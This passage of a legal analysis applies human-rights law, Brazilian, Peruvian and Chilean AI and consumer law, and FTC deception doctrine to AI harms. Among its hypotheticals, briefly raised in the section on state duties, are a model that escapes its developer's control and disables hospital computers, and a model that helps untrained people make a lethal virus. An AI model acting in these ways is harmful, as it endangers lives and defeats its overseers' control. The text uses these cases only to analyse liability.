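The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but this counts only towards the total of five because the EU is not a member state. Albania became the 21st signatory on June 15 (Council of Europe, 2026). Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have also signed. On October 23, 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the EU's ratification as the only one.

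The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification. If that ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on April 1, 2027. Switzerland is unlikely to ratify that soon. Its government has decided to ratify but plans to consult on the necessary legislation only in spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from OFCOM, the Swiss communications office.

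Several websites wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives November 1, 2025 as the starting date and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The Dutch database lists the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories, and France has not signed. Anyone who wants to rely on the treaty should check the current number of ratifications with the Council of Europe's Treaty Office.

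### The older duty to protect life

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights reads it as including a positive obligation to protect people from threats that the state did not create. Four judgments show how far this obligation might extend to AI.

*Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a London teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 shot and wounded him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had received enough warnings to stop the teacher. The Court held that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crime, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. It added that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. It found no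 breach because the police could not have known of such a risk to the family at any decisive point.

The Court has since applied the duty where nobody could have identified the victims in advance. In *Tagayeva v Russia* (2017), which concerned the Beslan school siege, it found a breach partly because the authorities had specific information about a planned attack on a school in the area.

*Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. In 1991 experts warned that methane might explode there. The authorities did not install a system to vent the gas, and in 1993 an explosion buried nearby slum houses and killed 39 people, including nine of Mr Öneryıldız's relatives. A Turkish court gave two mayors suspended fines worth less than ten euros each. The Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 2. It held that a state must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision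 of dangerous activities, public or private. The state must also inform the public about the risks and, after deaths caused by serious official negligence, be prepared to prosecute.

*Budayeva v Russia* (2008) concerned mudslides that hit the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000 and killed at least eight people. A state institute had warned that the dam protecting the town needed repair and had asked for observation posts, but the authorities neither repaired the dam nor set up the posts. The Court found a breach because officials had ignored foreseeable danger and had not warned residents. It also said that states deserve more latitude over natural hazards than over dangerous human activities, because natural hazards are harder to control.

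*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024, "KlimaSeniors") extended similar reasoning to climate change. An association of older Swiss women argued that heatwaves endangered them and that Switzerland was doing too little to cut emissions. The Court found a breach of Article 8, the right to private and family life, and did not decide the claim under Article 2. It held that states must set and meet binding targets and timetables for cutting emissions. Switzerland had no carbon budget and had missed an earlier target. The association could bring the case, but four individual women could not, because none had shown that climate change affected her severely enough.

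The United Nations has a similar rule. In 2018 its Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted General Comment 36 on the right to life. According to the Committee, states must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private persons and companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The comment is influential but not binding in itself, and individuals can complain to the Committee only about states that have accepted its complaints procedure.

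### A state that knows about a dangerous model

Suppose an AI company in a Council of Europe state tells a ministry that its new model can guide people without scientific training through making a lethal virus. The company plans to release the model in a month, and the ministry does nothing. No court has decided such a case, so the following table tentatively applies the existing legal authorities to it.

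| Authority | What the state would have to do | Main weakness of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Osman* | Use police powers once it learns that someone is planning an attack with the model | Until somebody has a plan, the risk is hard to call immediate |
| *Öneryıldız* | Set safety rules for such models, supervise the company and inform the public | The state may argue that the danger was still speculative |
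| *Budayeva* | Prepare warnings and medical supplies, even if the model comes from abroad | States have wide latitude over spending on emergencies |
| KlimaSeniors | Adopt measurable limits and deadlines for reducing the risk, and keep to them | AI risk has no agreed equivalent of an emissions target |
| General Comment 36 | Act on reasonably foreseeable threats from companies before anyone dies | The Committee's findings lack the binding force of a judgment |

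*Öneryıldız* is the closest match because the company's activity is dangerous, the state can regulate it, and an expert has described how it could kill people. Under *Osman*, the ministry could reply that it knew of no particular attacker or victim. That reply is much weaker under *Öneryıldız*, where the danger came from the activity itself and threatened everyone living nearby.

Foreseeability depends on how specific the warning was. The Istanbul experts had identified a particular gas at a particular tip. A public letter warning that advanced AI might cause human extinction is much less specific, and a government could cite experts who disagree. The company's test results would be far better evidence. But some uncertainty need not defeat the claim. In *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025), a case about decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples, the Court held that doubt about the exact effects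 on a particular person's health did not release Italy from its duty to protect the people living there.

A legislature can influence what the state foresees. If a statute makes developers report dangerous test results to a ministry, the ministry will find it hard to claim later that it did not know of the danger. A government that chooses not to require such reports might still lose, since *Osman* covers what the authorities ought to have known, and *Öneryıldız* requires them to supervise dangerous activities. But the families would have to prove what proper supervision would have revealed, perhaps without access to the company's files.

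Causation would probably be the harder problem. Nobody intended the gas explosion at the Istanbul tip, whereas a virus made with the model's help would involve the company, the attacker and perhaps the supplier of the materials. Under the test in KlimaSeniors, the families would need to show only that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that the deaths would never have happened if the state had acted. Delaying the release might meet that standard if no other model could have given the attacker the same help. If the attacker could have got it from a model that anyone can download from another country, the state would have a strong defence, at least against the claim that it should have stopped the release. It would still have to explain why it had not prepared hospitals or warned the public.

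If the model itself causes the deaths, for instance by disabling a hospital's computers after escaping its developer's control, no human attacker breaks the chain of causation between developer and victim. But foreseeability is harder to prove, because a state can more easily predict that a criminal will misuse instructions than that a particular model will behave in a specific harmful way. Records of similar behaviour in earlier tests would help the claimant considerably.

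The Framework Convention could strengthen such a claim despite having no court. The Strasbourg court often consults other treaties when it interprets the 1950 Convention, and in KlimaSeniors it relied on commitments states had made under climate agreements. If a state had ratified the Framework Convention but had no system for assessing AI risks, a claimant could cite that failure as evidence that the state's protection fell below an accepted standard. The treaty's exclusions and the discretion it gives each party would limit this argument.

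### A human right to protection from catastrophic AI harm

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that people have a human right to be protected by their states from catastrophic harm caused by AI. They mainly ask whether a state could still switch off dangerous AI systems if those systems one day had rights, so they need to establish what claims humans would have against those rights. They start from the rights to life and to security of person in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Covenant, then cite *Osman* and General Comment 36, among other authorities, for the principle that a state may be responsible if it fails to protect people from killers who do not act on its behalf. They conclude that states must protect humans from AI as individuals, as members of communities and as a species.

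General Comment 36 supports most of this, since the duty it describes covers any reasonably foreseeable threat to life from a private company. *Osman* gives weaker support, because its test covers only immediate danger to identified people, and the family lost on that point. The step from individuals to the species is also doubtful, because the right to life in these treaties belongs to individuals. But the argument hardly needs that step, since an event that threatens everyone also threatens each person's right to life.

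Alexander and Simon also suggest that human extinction by AI would probably qualify as a crime against humanity. That seems wrong if the extinction were accidental, because the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires an attack on civilians that furthers the policy of a state or organisation.

The largest gap in the argument is that Alexander and Simon analyse US law in most of their paper, because many leading AI companies are American, but the right to state protection is unusually weak there. The United States is not a party to the European Convention. It has ratified the Covenant but does not allow individuals to complain to the Committee. In *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989), its Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally oblige the government to protect people from private violence.

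Jurisdiction also limits cross-border claims within Europe. In *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), young people in Portugal sued their own country and 32 others over their emissions. The Strasbourg court held that the 32 other states had no jurisdiction over the applicants for this purpose. Someone in Lisbon injured by a French company's model would probably face the same obstacle in a case against France. A complaint to the UN Committee might overcome it, because France accepts the Committee's complaints procedure and General Comment 36 expressly covers companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad.

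## Rights lists and consumer codes together: Latin America

Under the Strasbourg cases, a person harmed by AI has a claim against the state. In Brazil, that person can often sue the company instead, without waiting for an AI statute, because the Consumer Defence Code of 1990 makes suppliers liable even if they were not careless. Brazil's Congress has been debating since 2023 whether to add a list of rights for everyone affected by AI. Peru has an AI law but no fines for breaking it. Chile's Supreme Court has made a company delete a customer's brain data, even though the country has no AI law.

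| Legal text | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: Consumer Defence Code | In force | Consumers, and anyone injured by a defective product or service | Injured people, consumer agencies, prosecutors, associations |
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law | In force | People whose data a company processes | The same, plus the data protection authority |
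| Brazil: AI bill, PL 2338/2023 | Bill, passed by the Senate only | Anyone AI affects, directly or indirectly | Sector regulators, a coordinating authority and the courts |
| Brazil: AI consumer bill, PL 4089/2024 | Bill, approved by one committee in June | Consumers | Probably the existing consumer agencies |
| Peru: Law 31814 and its regulation | In force, with duties phased in by sector | People affected by AI | A government secretariat supervises but has no AI fines to impose |
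| Chile: constitutional protection of brain activity | In force | Everyone | The courts |
| Chile: AI bill | Bill, sent to the Senate in October 2025 | People affected by AI | The new data protection agency |

### The rights in Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Senate passed PL 2338/2023 on December 10, 2024. The text before the National Congress of Brazil (2024) covers any person or group that an AI system affects "directly or indirectly". If a retail chain in São Paulo used AI to screen job applicants and to decide which customers get refunds, the bill would protect both the applicants and the customers, because people don't need to have bought anything to be covered.

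Article 5 gives every affected person the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, to have privacy and not to suffer unlawful discrimination, including a right to have discriminatory bias corrected. Article 6 also gives people affected by high-risk systems the right to demand an explanation, challenge the result and ask for a human to review it.

These rights cover a system's "decision, recommendation or forecast". That wording avoids the dispute in the EU over whether software or a recruiter made the decision. If the chain's software recommends rejecting an applicant and a recruiter agrees, the applicant can still demand an explanation of the recommendation.

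The exceptions are broad, though. Human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. A company doesn't need human supervision of a high-risk system if supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as it adopts effective alternatives. Explanations must respect trade secrets, and a regulator would set the deadlines for them later, so an applicant couldn't tell from the bill alone how much the chain must reveal or how soon it must answer.

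### Risk classes and the impact assessment

Like the EU's AI Act, the bill bans some uses of AI and puts extra duties on others. It bans systems meant to induce people to behave in ways that harm their health, safety or fundamental rights, and systems that use someone's personality or past behaviour to assess how likely they are to commit a crime. The high-risk list includes recruitment, but senators removed social media algorithms from it, MundoCoop reported.

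The bill encourages, but does not require, a company to carry out a preliminary assessment to work out its system's risk class. The authorities treat an assessment as good practice when they decide on a penalty, and it can earn the company priority treatment in conformity checks. If a company puts its system in too low a risk class, the authority can reclassify it after hearing the company's defence, and can order a full assessment.

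That full algorithmic impact assessment is compulsory for high-risk systems. It analyses the system's effects on fundamental rights and sets out measures to prevent, reduce or reverse the harmful ones. The developer or the deployer must carry it out, depending on their role in supplying and using the system. The São Paulo chain could have to do one, whereas an ordinary private employer in the EU is exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. The chain would also have to publish its conclusions, except for trade secrets.

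Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* reports that, shortly before the vote, the senator in charge of the text removed workers' participation in drafting these assessments. He also removed provisions on mass layoffs. He made both changes in response to requests from the National Confederation of Industries. Workers' participation matters for a hiring tool because the people who know how managers really use its scores are mostly employees.

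The bill also treats large-scale danger as a matter of rights, defining systemic risk as potential adverse effects of general-purpose and generative AI "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". A model that could help someone make a pathogen would fit this definition, because a pandemic would affect the right to life. But most of the bill does not apply to research, development and testing before release, so a dangerous model that was never released would largely fall outside it. The Council of Europe's treaty has a similar gap.

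### Liability and penalties

Lawmakers rewrote the liability rules several times. The original 2023 bill made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) and presumed fault for other systems. In *Inteligência Artificial e o Direito do Consumidor*, the law firm TozziniFreire counted five references to the Consumer Code in that version's 45 articles but still expected the two laws to conflict, above all over liability. For example, the supplier of a low-risk chatbot could have tried to rebut the presumption of fault under the AI law but would still have been strictly liable under the Code.

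The consumer association Idec (2024) wanted to remove the problem by making everyone who supplies or uses any AI system strictly and jointly liable. It argued, among other things, that the companies that develop, distribute and use AI have unequal information, and that those that only use it are vulnerable. The Senate instead kept the Consumer Code for harm that arises in a consumer relationship. In other cases, the Civil Code and other special laws apply, and a judge choosing between fault and strict liability must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk.

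The retail chain's customers and job applicants would therefore have different claims for compensation. A customer harmed by the chain's AI would not need to prove carelessness. An applicant might need to, unless the judge accepted that screening people by AI is inherently risky, because a general clause of the Civil Code imposes strict liability for inherently risky activities. The bill still helps the applicant, because it requires judges to reverse the burden of proof when the way a system works makes proof excessively hard for the victim.

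Fines under Brazil's AI bill would reach R$50 million or 2 percent of turnover, according to Marcasur's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate*. Brazil's data protection law already uses the same figures, capping fines at R$50 million per infringement. R$50 million is under €10 million, far below the EU AI Act's €35 million or 7 percent. The bill also provides the power to suspend a system, which would probably be a greater threat to a large AI company than the fines.

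Sector regulators, such as the central bank for lenders, would do most of the enforcing. Brasil de Fato describes the new national AI system's role as residual. Where no sector regulator exists, the system's coordinating authority would have full power to make rules, inspect and punish. Two senators tried to delete that power, calling it an undue concentration of authority, according to a Senado Federal (Brazilian Senate) report on the amendments. Without that power, hiring software might have had no specialised regulator. Most observers expect the data protection authority, the ANPD, to take the coordinating role.

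### Where the bill stands

The bill has spent almost two years in the Chamber of Deputies. Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. Agreement with the Senate matters because any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back to the senators. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On October 1 the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

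The Chamber has little time left this year to vote on the AI bill. On December 2, Motta announced a three-week push to clear pending votes before the recess on December 23, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities. Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, adds that the newly elected deputies take office on February 1. The Chamber's rules shelve many of its unfinished bills when its term ends, but the AI bill should survive because it came from the Senate. Nobody in Brazil can rely on the bill until both houses agree on a text and the president signs it.

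### Similar protections, given to consumers

On June 23, 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a different bill, which combines PL 4089/2024 with two later proposals. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the bill would require companies to tell consumers clearly when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content, and to explain in plain language what their algorithms are for. Consumers could ask for the criteria behind an automated decision, appeal it and have a person review it. The bill would also ban algorithmic discrimination.

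Much of this resembles Articles 5 and 6 of the Senate's bill, but the two texts would treat the people in the retail example differently. The consumer bill would not cover the rejected applicant, who is seeking work, not buying anything. It may well be the better law for the customer. Under the Senate's bill, she could demand an explanation and a human review only if the refund system were high-risk, which seems unlikely. The consumer bill offers both for automated decisions, whether or not the system is high-risk.

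It would also let consumers ask a company to delete their personal data from the databases it uses to train or run AI, except for information in the credit system. The Senate's general list has no such right. Honouring these requests might be expensive, since deleting a record from a training database does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and the committee's text does not make clear whether the company would have to retrain the model.

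The consumer framing would have an advantage in enforcement. Article 56 of the Consumer Code lets agencies punish breaches of any consumer protection rule, not only those in the Code. If Congress made the new duties part of consumer law, the Procons, the state and municipal consumer agencies that already handle complaints about banks and phone companies, could probably enforce them immediately. The coordinating authority in the Senate's bill would first have to write regulations and hire staff. The Senate's bill would be stronger on prevention because it makes an impact assessment compulsory.

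A legislature could combine rights lists with consumer codes by giving the rights to everyone affected and letting consumer agencies enforce them when a consumer is involved. Brazil's data protection law already does something similar by letting people exercise their data rights through consumer agencies.

### Strict liability and the bystander rule

The Consumer Code is based on the idea that consumers are the vulnerable party. A 2024 Correio Braziliense article marking the code's 34th anniversary calls it pioneering because it put protecting people first when the law still gave priority to property.

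Under Articles 12 and 14, the maker of a defective product or the provider of a defective service must compensate people it injures, regardless of fault. A product or service is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect. If a shop's AI assistant tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas, the customer has to show that she followed the advice and that the gas injured her. The shop is then liable, even if it tested the assistant carefully, unless it proves that its service had no defect or that the customer or a third party was solely to blame.

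If her flatmate also breathes the gas, he can sue on the same terms. Article 17 treats all victims of such an event as consumers, even if they had no dealings with the supplier. The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most federal law, has applied this rule to people on the ground injured by a falling aircraft. It has also made banks pay people whose identities fraudsters used to open accounts. Both lines of cases are relevant to AI harms. For example, someone whose face a criminal clones to fool a bank's verification software would have a claim, even if she was never the bank's customer.

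Article 17 thus protects many victims who bought nothing, whom consumer law elsewhere often leaves out. But it applies only to injuries from defective products and services, so it gives bystanders compensation but not all the other rights of a consumer. The rejected applicant could argue that the software vendor supplied a defective service and that she was its victim. The vendor would reply that selling business software to a large retailer is not a consumer transaction. The vendor's argument seems stronger, though a court concerned about applicants' vulnerability might disagree.

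The courts created a modest right to explanation for credit scores years before anyone proposed an AI law. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice held that companies may calculate credit scores without consent, but that consumers can ask which personal information the companies used and where it came from. The formula remains a trade secret. The Court also held companies liable if they use excessive or sensitive data, or if credit is refused because of wrong or outdated information.

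### Data protection without a guaranteed human

The General Data Protection Law of 2018 covers people whether or not they are consumers, which makes it more useful to the rejected applicant. Article 20 lets her request a review of any solely automated decision that affects her interests, expressly including decisions that define her professional or credit profile. The company must explain its criteria and procedures. If it refuses because of trade secrets, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

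However, the law does not say who must carry out the review. An earlier version required a natural person to do it. Congress tried to restore a form of that requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. A company can therefore argue that a second algorithm may review the first. Both pending bills would close this gap, the Senate's for high-risk systems and the committee's for consumers.

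The ANPD has shown it can act quickly. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI or face a fine of R$50,000 a day. It lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to inform users properly and make it easier for them to object. In January 2026 the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat combined the two framings in their response to sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok.

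### Suing for a whole group

Since 1985, Brazilian law has allowed public civil actions over harm to the environment, consumers and other shared interests. Prosecutors, public defenders, government bodies and associations can bring them. An association must normally have existed for at least a year and have a relevant purpose in its statutes. It usually pays no court costs, even if it loses, unless it acted in bad faith.

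The Consumer Code distinguishes the interests that such an action can protect:

- Diffuse interests belong to people nobody can list, such as everyone exposed to a misleading advertisement. The court can order the conduct to stop and award damages, which go to a public fund.
- Collective interests belong to a group with a legal tie to each other or to the defendant, such as all the customers of one bank.
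- Homogeneous individual interests are separate losses with a common cause. One judgment establishes liability, and each victim then proves her own loss.

Idec brought this kind of action against ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in São Paulo. In 2018 the company installed advertising screens with cameras that estimated the age, gender and emotions of passengers on the platforms. ViaQuatro argued that the system detected faces without identifying anybody. Hardly any passenger could have shown a loss worth suing over, and many never noticed the cameras. A judge ordered the company to switch the cameras off and in 2021 awarded R$100,000 for collective harm. An appeal court raised the award to R$500,000 in 2023.

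The choice of framing need not matter much if the procedure allows both arguments. In this case, Idec could argue that ViaQuatro had violated the passengers' privacy and had also abused its position as their supplier. The weak point was the amount, since half a million reais is a small sum for a metro operator and the order to stop probably cost it more.

Article 11 of the Senate's AI bill would connect the new rights to this procedure by allowing individual or collective claims in court. An association could then sue over a hiring tool on behalf of all the applicants it assessed, without relying on a consumer relationship. Labour prosecutors can already bring such a case because a 1995 statute prohibits discrimination in access to employment, but they would have to obtain the evidence themselves. A published impact assessment would give them a starting point for that investigation.

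### Peru: duties without fines

Peru enacted Law 31814 in July 2023, before the EU finished its AI Act. The short law promotes AI for economic and social development, states principles such as privacy and ethical development, and puts a secretariat of the prime minister's office in charge. It does not create a legal claim for people harmed by AI.

Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, a regulation the government published in September 2025, supplied the detail. It took effect in January 2026. It prohibits certain uses, including manipulating people's behaviour and predicting crimes by profiling individuals, and classes others as high-risk, including hiring, credit and access to social programmes. Companies using high-risk systems must tell people about them and provide for human oversight. These duties take effect in stages over a period of up to four years, with sectors such as health and finance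 among the first.

A rejected applicant in Lima could thus point to a binding duty that an applicant in São Paulo could not, at least once the deadline for the employer's sector has passed. Punishing a breach would be harder, because neither the law nor the regulation has its own scale of fines, and under Peruvian administrative law an authority generally needs a statute to impose a fine. The secretariat can supervise and refer cases to other authorities.

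Those authorities would apply laws that do have penalties. The data protection authority could act if the employer mishandled her data, and the labour inspectorate could act if the employer discriminated against her. If she were a customer, the consumer agency Indecopi could fine the company roughly 2.5 million soles for the most serious breaches of Peru's consumer code. A Peruvian lawyer would therefore bring the complaint under one of the older laws and use the AI regulation mainly as evidence of what a careful company should have done.

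### Chile: a constitutional right against a seller

Chile's government proposed an AI law in May 2024. The bill would ban systems that pose an unacceptable risk and impose duties on high-risk ones. Companies would classify their own products. The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires the law to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had promoted the amendment, later tested it by buying an Insight headset from the American company Emotiv. The device records the brain's electrical activity and estimates, among other things, how focused or stressed the wearer is. Girardi used the free version of the service. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without a paid licence.

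He filed a protection action rather than a consumer complaint. A protection action is a fast constitutional procedure that Chileans can use against private companies as well as the state. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used the data for research only after anonymizing it. An appeal court rejected his claim, but in August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had infringed his mental integrity and privacy. It held that accepting general terms was not enough, because using someone's brain data for research requires specific consent. The Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to check whether the sale and use of the device complied with Chilean rules.

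In a deception case, Emotiv could have defended itself by showing that its terms were clear. Under the rights framing, clear terms would not have been enough unless they included a separate request for permission to use the data in research. Girardi also did not have to prove that he had lost money or suffered any injury.

The ruling has limits that a consumer case might have avoided. The deletion order covers only Girardi's data, and courts do not award damages in a protection action. Unless the authorities intervened, other owners of the headset would each have to bring their own action, normally within 30 days of the infringement or of learning about it. By contrast, Chile's consumer agency, Sernac, can sue on behalf of all of a company's customers and have unfair terms struck out for everyone.

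A new data protection law was due to take effect on December 1, 2026. It creates an agency that can impose fines of up to about US$1.5 million for the most serious breaches, and higher fines on large companies that reoffend. It also gives people a right to an explanation and human intervention when an automated decision significantly affects them. The AI bill would have the same agency enforce its rules.

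## Deception and unfairness: US federal and Canadian consumer law

In Chile, Emotiv lost even though Girardi had accepted its terms. In the United States, the FTC would have started by examining those terms and whatever else Emotiv told customers about their brain data. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so the FTC relies on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938. Canada's Parliament considered an AI statute for two and a half years, but the bill died in January 2025. Canadians therefore rely mostly on misleading-advertising law, provincial statutes and negligence claims. Two federal bills from June 2026 would add to these.

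### The tests for deception and unfairness

A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC adopted this test in 1983 and repeated it in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. It presumes that express claims are material. A company must have evidence for an objective claim about its product before making it.

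Congress wrote the unfairness test into the Act in 1994, as 15 U.S.C. 45(n). A practice is unfair only if all of the following are true:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The same provision lets the FTC treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the primary basis for finding it. To find an AI system unfair, the FTC therefore has to show the injury, even if the system violates a principle such as equal treatment.

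### A company that promises and a company that stays silent

Suppose two companies, Aster and Birch, sell health chatbots, and both chatbots sometimes recommend a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. Aster's website claims that doctors test every version for safety, but no doctor has ever tested one. Birch's website says that its chatbot answers health questions, but the site does not mention safety or testing.

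| Question | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a misleading claim or omission? | Yes, an express and false claim | Only if reasonable users would infer a promise from its marketing |
| Is it material? | Yes, the FTC presumes so | Probably, if the FTC can prove the implied promise |
| Is substantial injury likely? | Yes, if the errors are frequent or serious enough | The same |
| Can users reasonably avoid it? | No, since the claim discourages them from checking | Disputed, since Birch will argue that they could read the packet |
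| Do benefits outweigh the injury? | Probably not, if testing would keep most of the benefits | The same |

Aster breaks the law on the day it publishes the claim, even if its chatbot has not yet hurt anybody. It can end the deception by deleting that one sentence, which would remove a false reassurance but leave the chatbot just as dangerous. Deception law thus gives a cautious company a reason to say little about safety, and its lawyers may even strike out true claims that would be expensive to prove. But customers can press companies to say more. A hospital choosing between the two products would probably ask for test results, and Birch would have to answer.

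In 1984, the FTC held that International Harvester's failure to warn customers adequately about a danger in its petrol tractors was unfair but not deceptive. The tractors could spray hot fuel over drivers who opened the fuel cap while the engine was hot, and the fuel had burned several people and killed at least one. The FTC did not find deception because the company had said nothing that was misleading without a warning, and the accidents were too rare to contradict what buyers ordinarily assume about a tractor. It found the failure to warn unfair because the injuries were severe, farmers could not avoid a danger they did not know about, and a warning would have cost little.

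Unfairness could reach Birch in the same way. Birch would argue that its chatbot helps people who can't get a doctor's appointment, but the relevant comparison is with a tested chatbot, which would keep most of that benefit. To comply, Birch would have to address the danger, for example by testing the answers or blocking questions about doses. A legislature can also deal with companies that say nothing about safety by making them disclose their safety practices, as California does for the largest AI developers. A company that has to describe its testing can be caught lying about it.

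### Rite Aid, DoNotPay and Rytr

The FTC's best-known use of unfairness against AI is its December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other misconduct. According to the FTC's complaint, the software produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or threw out innocent customers. They searched an eleven-year-old girl because of a false match. False matches were more likely in stores in Black and Asian communities than in White ones.

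Rite Aid had not told shoppers about the software, so the FTC had no false promise to challenge, but it could argue that people cannot avoid a system they do not know about. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and settled, without shoppers receiving any money. The settlement barred the company from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to test any other automated biometric security system before using it.

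A rights claim might have been harder to bring. The federal statute against discrimination in public places covers hotels and restaurants but not most shops, and the older civil rights statute that does cover shops requires proof of intentional discrimination. In this case the consumer framing filled a gap in American rights law. It also led to preventive duties, but only for one company and after the harm had occurred.

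The FTC's case against DoNotPay was an ordinary deception case. The company advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and claimed that it could produce valid legal documents. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. To settle, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It can continue to sell the service, but it may no longer claim that the service performs like a professional unless it has evidence.

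Sayyed (2026), in a comment to the FTC, lists DoNotPay with similar cases against IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado. The IntelliVision case shows that companies have different obligations concerning bias under deception and unfairness. The company advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked the evidence for that claim. Like Aon, IntelliVision could have complied by changing its advertising, whereas Rite Aid had to switch its system off.

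The Rytr case shows where the FTC currently sees the limit of its powers. Rytr sells an AI writing tool with a function that wrote product reviews. It was among five companies that the FTC pursued in September 2024 under Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. It argued that Rytr had given them the means to deceive others and that offering the function was itself unfair. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews, and the FTC approved the order that December over two dissents.

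A year later, under a new chairman who had written one of those dissents, the FTC cancelled the order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives its reasons. A supplier may be liable for a customer's deception if it writes the deceptive material itself, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint established none of these. It did not allege that anyone had published a false review, and it acknowledged that customers could honestly use the product to produce a first draft to edit. The unfairness claim failed because the complaint contained no facts showing actual or likely injury.

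The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued in his dissent that the original theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a pencil maker has no record of what its customers write. If the FTC had investigated further, Rytr's records of people generating thousands of reviews might have shown that it had reason to know about fraud. But the objection to the complaint as written is hard to answer, because the test requires actual or likely injury and the complaint gave no example. Rytr consented to losing the order, so nobody argued for keeping it, and no court reviewed either decision.

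Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will now require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness authority. The statute requires less, because "likely to cause" allows the FTC to act before anyone gets hurt. Before acting against Birch, the current FTC would probably want reports of overdoses, or at least test results showing how often the chatbot gets doses wrong.

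### Deception as an argument against correcting bias

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review past orders and reconsider those that "unduly burden AI innovation". The withdrawal of the Rytr order was the first result of that review, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*. The agency still promises to pursue companies that lie about what their AI can do, and it also wants to extend deception law in a new direction.

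The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) deals with companies that steer an AI system's output away from what consumers reasonably expect. The FTC reasons that consumers generally expect accuracy, so a company that secretly pursues another aim probably deceives them. The proposal's main example is a company that alters its system's output to comply with Colorado's AI statute. Complying with the state law would not be a defence, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement*. The company might avoid deceiving consumers by openly describing what its model is designed to do.

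A vendor might find that its hiring software ranks disabled applicants too low and adjust the scores. The adjustment may protect the vendor from a discrimination suit, but under the FTC's proposal it might deceive employers who thought they were buying the most accurate prediction available. The FTC's theory depends on the unadjusted score being accurate, which the two sides often dispute. If the software had marked applicants down for employment gaps unrelated to their ability, correcting the scores would make them more accurate, and the employer would have no grounds for complaint.

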